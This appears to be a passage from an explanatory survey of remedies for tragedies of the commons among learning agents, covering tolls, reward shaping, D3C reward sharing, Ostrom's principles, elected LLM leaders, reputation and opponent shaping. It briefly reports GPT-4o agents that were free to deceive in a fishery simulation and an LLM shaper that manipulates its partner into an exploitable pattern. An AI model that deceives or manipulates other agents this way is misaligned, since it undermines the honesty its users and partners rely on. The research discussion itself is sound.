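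Ramos and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated networks, the largest with 360,600 drivers. With tolls, travel times came within 0.05% of the optimum on average. On a scale where 100% is the optimum, learners without tolls averaged 89.7%. Tolls helped most where self-interest had done the most harm. Without them, learners reached only 66.7% on one network but 98.7% on the largest. A method based on the difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer did about as well as the tolls, but it required a central authority that knew how delay depends on traffic.

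The proof that drivers will always learn the optimum is weaker than these results. It assumes that each driver tries every route infinitely often, but in the algorithm the chance of trying a random route shrinks by a constant factor every day. With a factor of 0.99, a driver would try a random route on only about 99 days in total.

The toll also fails when a driver's own delay doesn't reflect the harm they cause. Under this formula, the impatient driver who triggered a jam at the bottleneck would owe almost nothing for causing other people more than an hour of delay.

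### Adding the harm to the reward

A designer who controls the learner can subtract the external cost from its reward instead of collecting money. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues did this in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), using the two-route network where learning cars had earlier failed to settle. To measure a car's effect on others, they reran each simulated day without that car and compared the other drivers' travel times. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, both when each car's reward depended only on its own time and when it also included the car's effect on every driver.

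| Learning algorithm | Cars, own time only | Cars, effect on others included | Human drivers, own time only | Human drivers, effect on others included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| Independent Q-learning | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

With the first two algorithms, the cars came close to the best combination of routes after about 100 days. The human drivers stayed on the short route, and the only equilibrium for selfish cars was to take it too. That equilibrium was also the social optimum, so there was no tragedy of the commons to fix. The new reward helped the cars find an outcome that was already in their own interest.

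The reward also gave other drivers far more weight than a corrective charge would. A car lost about 193 points for delaying someone by 2 seconds and 200 for delaying someone by 21 seconds, while it lost about 60 for its own trip. This did no harm here because the best route for each car was also the best for everyone else.

On a model of the road network of Saint-Arnoult, the selfish equilibrium differs from the optimum, so the method had room to improve on it. Total travel time for 111 drivers fell by only 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, while the runs with selfish cars varied by about 16 seconds. Six of the ten cars became faster and four became slower. The cars had trained for only 300 days, so the method might do better with more training.

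The calculation also requires a lot of computing, because covering all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' routes takes 10,240 extra simulations. Nobody can rerun a real day with one car missing, so the method needs a simulator that predicts delays well.

### Learning how much reward to share

A designer may not know the external cost or control all the agents. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let the agents work out a correction themselves. Each agent divides its reward among all the agents, including itself, and trains on what it keeps plus what it receives. At first it keeps 99%. From time to time it makes a small random change to its shares and trains with the new shares for a while. If its results get worse, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues derived this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the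 agents' current behaviour.

If each agent on the two-agent channel gave a quarter of its reward to the other, both would slow from 0.333 to 0.3. If each gave half, both would earn the average of the two payoffs and settle at the optimum of 0.25.

One of the tests used a road network in which a shortcut makes everyone slower (Braess's paradox). Four drivers could choose between two routes, each with a narrow road that took 10 minutes for each driver on it and a wide road that always took 45 minutes. When two drivers used each route, everyone needed 65 minutes. A shortcut between the two narrow roads saved time for any single driver who took it, but when all four took it, each needed 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while those that shared rewards came close to the best average. A city can also fix the problem by closing the shortcut.

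In the game where agents must clean a river before apples grow, five agents earned more with reward sharing than without it, both individually and in total. Agents that trained only on the group's total reward always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing. The agents that shared rewards took turns, so each earned something. In another game, two agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, went back to taking them for a while, and then stopped again.

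Sharing rewards creates a new dilemma. If one agent on the channel gives away half its reward, the other gives nothing, and each then chooses its best rate, the sharing agent ends up with 0.08 and the other with 0.16. Two agents that both share get 0.125 each, and two that don't share get 0.111 each. Each agent therefore gets more by not sharing, whatever the other does. D3C avoids this only because its agents follow a fixed rule for changing their shares instead of choosing the shares that would maximize their own reward. The agents also have to report their rewards truthfully, which a self-interested owner might not allow.

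### Limits, quotas and monitoring

A speed limit or a quota does not require putting a price on harm, but it needs an enforcer. If ten agents on the channel each have a quota of 0.05, one of them can earn about 0.051 more by breaking it. If the operator catches a quarter of such breaches, the fine has to exceed 0.20 to deter them, which is eight times what an agent normally earns. The fine in the driving experiment of Cabrales and colleagues was much too small by this standard. It cost a fast driver £1 on average, while a fast trip without an accident earned £14 more than a slow one. A fixed quota can also become too generous when the resource shrinks, as the fishery example showed.

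The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. She identified eight principles behind the lasting ones. Two of these principles concern enforcement. The people who watch the resource are users or answer to the users. People who break a rule face a small penalty at first, and larger ones if the breaches are serious or continue.

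Monitoring can take little effort when the rules give people a reason to do it. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will notice if the current one runs over time. Small first penalties also limit the damage when observers make mistakes, whereas an agent that retaliates forever can destroy cooperation after misreading a single speed. These arrangements depend on fairly stable groups whose members know one another, so they are harder to copy among anonymous programs that can leave and return under a new name.

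The rule for dividing what a commons produces also affects cooperation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated agents that either contributed to local pools or gave nothing, and copied neighbours who did better. Each pool grew and was then divided among the agents around it. When everyone got an equal share, free-riders did best and cooperation fell to nearly zero. When shares matched contributions, about half the agents cooperated, but wealth became very unequal and the poorest no longer had enough to contribute.

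Oin and colleagues then trained a central planner to divide the pools. On one type of network, nearly all the agents cooperated, and inequality was less than half its level under proportional shares. The planner had learned to protect poorly connected agents from poverty, reward contributions from agents with an average number of links, and redistribute wealth away from the best connected. It never controlled the agents' choices, but it required information about everyone's resources and links.

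### Elected leaders among language models

Faulkner and colleagues added elections to the GovSim fishery. In each of up to six cycles, four candidates proposed a harvesting policy and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the harvest, but every agent still chose its own catch in private. Afterwards only the winner saw the true catches, and it then reported on them and opened a discussion. The researchers gave the candidates attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive.

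Across three models from OpenAI and Google, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader who values the group | 221 | 5.8 |
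| Permanent self-interested leader | 165 | 3.2 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections, and a competitive one did worse than having no leader. Elections are mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which leader is good. Voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups overstates the effect of voting. Half the agents in an elected group were candidates, and in some versions three of the four candidates had instructions to care about the group. These agents took small catches whether or not they won, while all the agents in leaderless groups had neutral instructions. Appointing one of the same four candidates at random would separate the effect of the election from that of having restrained members. The system also depends on agents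 following advice that nobody enforces, and on leaders reporting catches that only they can see. In groups that were free to deceive, GPT-4o agents with elected leaders harvested 168 instead of 179.

### Reputation and gossip in the apple game

Reputation can spread the work of enforcement across the group. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten independent learners in a version of the apple game where each agent judged the others it could see. Eating one of the last two apples in view earned a bad mark, and standing beside such an apple without eating it earned a good one. Firing at an agent in good standing also earned a bad mark, but firing at one with a bad reputation did not. Agents averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents or, in another version, with those of the whole group.

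Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the orchard. With reputation, it rose above 110. Group-wide gossip gave the largest harvests, but they were divided less equally, perhaps because every agent could recognise one with a bad reputation and keep knocking it out of the game. Local gossip kept most of the increase in harvest without this inequality.

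Agents that did not share their opinions also passed 110, so most of the improvement did not require gossip. It probably came mainly from how Wu and Silva built reputation into the reward. At every step, each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward for any apple it had picked. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 therefore earned the equivalent of an apple every two steps without picking anything.

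In a second experiment, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in small groups that changed every round. Agents without reputation learned to defect, while those with reputation cooperated about 95% of the time. Defecting gained an agent 1 point a round, but the difference between the best and worst reputation was worth 2. Reputation here acts as a corrective charge that depends on the agents' opinions of one another, which they form by rules that Wu and Silva wrote.

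Such a system needs agents that can recognise one another and agree on what counts as bad behaviour. It also assumes honesty, though a self-interested agent could spread false opinions about its rivals. Wu and Silva leave that problem for later work. Outside a simulation, reputation matters only if it affects what an agent earns, for example because others refuse to deal with it.

### Altruism and fairness in the reward

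A designer can also make learners care directly about what others earn, as CoPO did for cars. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism with a preference for equality. With two agents, each learns from

(α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number α sets how much weight an agent gives itself. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. If α is 1/2 and the returns are 90 and 10, the result is 50 when ρ is 1 but 40 when ρ is 1/2. Returns of 50 each give 50 in both cases.

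In a two-agent apple game, agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6 together collected 0.72 apples a step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.58 for agents trained on the average of both rewards. These figures come from one training run per method. The manuscript also carries a 2022 conference heading, so its baselines are several years old. The evidence from the river-cleaning game is better because each method had ten runs. Both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning in nine of the ten runs with the combined reward, and in none of the runs with selfish agents.

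Fairness alone did little to preserve the apples. With five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even an extreme value only partly prevented the decline. A preference for equality can't prevent harm that everyone does to the same extent. The selfish pair already took almost identical shares of the harvest while stripping the orchard, and the four farms that all pump fast earn exactly the same amount.

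Altruism addresses the harm, but others can exploit it. Suppose one agent on the channel gives both payoffs equal weight while its partner is selfish. The altruist keeps slowing down to make room until it sends nothing, and the selfish agent sends at 1/2 and earns 0.25. The group's total is as high as possible, but the altruist gets none of it. The agents trained with the combined reward also tended not to punish free-riders, which would leave them open to this kind of exploitation. The method suits a team whose designer controls every agent and can let each one see what the others earn.

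Hand-written social rewards are also easy to get wrong. In Fair-Aurora, for instance, the link was split most unequally under the heaviest penalty. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* instead trains a neural network to predict rewards from comparisons of whole episodes. An automatic judge picks the better of two episodes by a chosen measure, such as the total harvest or how evenly the agents shared it. The network learns to give higher rewards to what agents did in the better episode, and the agents then train on its predictions. In the apple game, these agents matched the chosen goals more closely than agents with ordinary rewards did. The judge has to see the whole group, and the method has so far had only this one test.

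### Learners that shape one another

The remedies described so far change what agents earn or what they value. Opponent shaping leaves an agent self-interested but has it consider how its actions change what others learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017).

An independent learner improves its payoff against the other agent's present policy. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent improves its payoff against the policy the other will have after its next learning step. Let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' payoffs, x₁ and x₂ their actions, and η the other agent's step size. To a first approximation, agent 1 adds this term to the ordinary slope of its payoff:

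η × (∂V₁/∂x₂) × (∂²V₂/∂x₁∂x₂).

The first derivative measures how the other agent's action affects agent 1's payoff, and the second measures how agent 1's action affects the direction in which the other agent learns.

On the channel, this term makes overuse worse. When agent 2 speeds up, agent 1 loses x₁ per unit, and when agent 1 speeds up, agent 2's slope falls by 1 per unit. Multiplying these two negative numbers by the step size η gives +ηx₁, so the LOLA agent speeds up to make the other slow down. With a step size of 0.5, it settles at 1/2 against an independent learner, which slows to 1/4. The LOLA agent earns 0.125 and its partner 0.0625. If both agents use the extra term, each sends at 0.4 and earns 0.08, less than the 0.111 that each of two independent learners earns.

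Shaping can support cooperation when agents meet repeatedly and their policies respond to past moves. An agent that copies its partner's last move gives the partner a reason to learn to cooperate. Two LOLA agents learned this strategy, known as tit-for-tat, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where independent learners usually end up defecting.

LOLA needs to know how the other agent learns, looks only one learning step ahead, and assumes that the other agent is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. The two fast agents on the channel make this mistake.

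Advantage Alignment, a later method, works with larger networks and more than two agents. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour. The method multiplies the action's advantage for the other agent by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages, then adds the result to the action's advantage for the agent itself. If recent events have gone well for the agent, it learns to favour actions that help the other, and if they have gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt the other. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat but doesn't need a hand-written rule about what counts as cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models that negotiate, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment.

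Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested a different successor on pairs of small language models. One model was an independent learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for steering what its partner learned. When both models were independent learners, they learned to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and each earned 1 point a round. A shaper instead led its partner into a pattern that the shaper could exploit. In a stag hunt, the same method helped both agents reach the better outcome.

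The results of Garcia Segura and colleagues fit the difference between coordination failures and tragedies of the commons. In a stag hunt, the shaper gains most when its partner also does well, so its self-interest is enough to lead both out of a coordination failure. In a prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gains most by defecting while its partner keeps cooperating. The two agents can restrain each other only if both can shape or retaliate and they meet repeatedly. A driver who passes thousands of strangers a day has little chance to influence how any of them drives.
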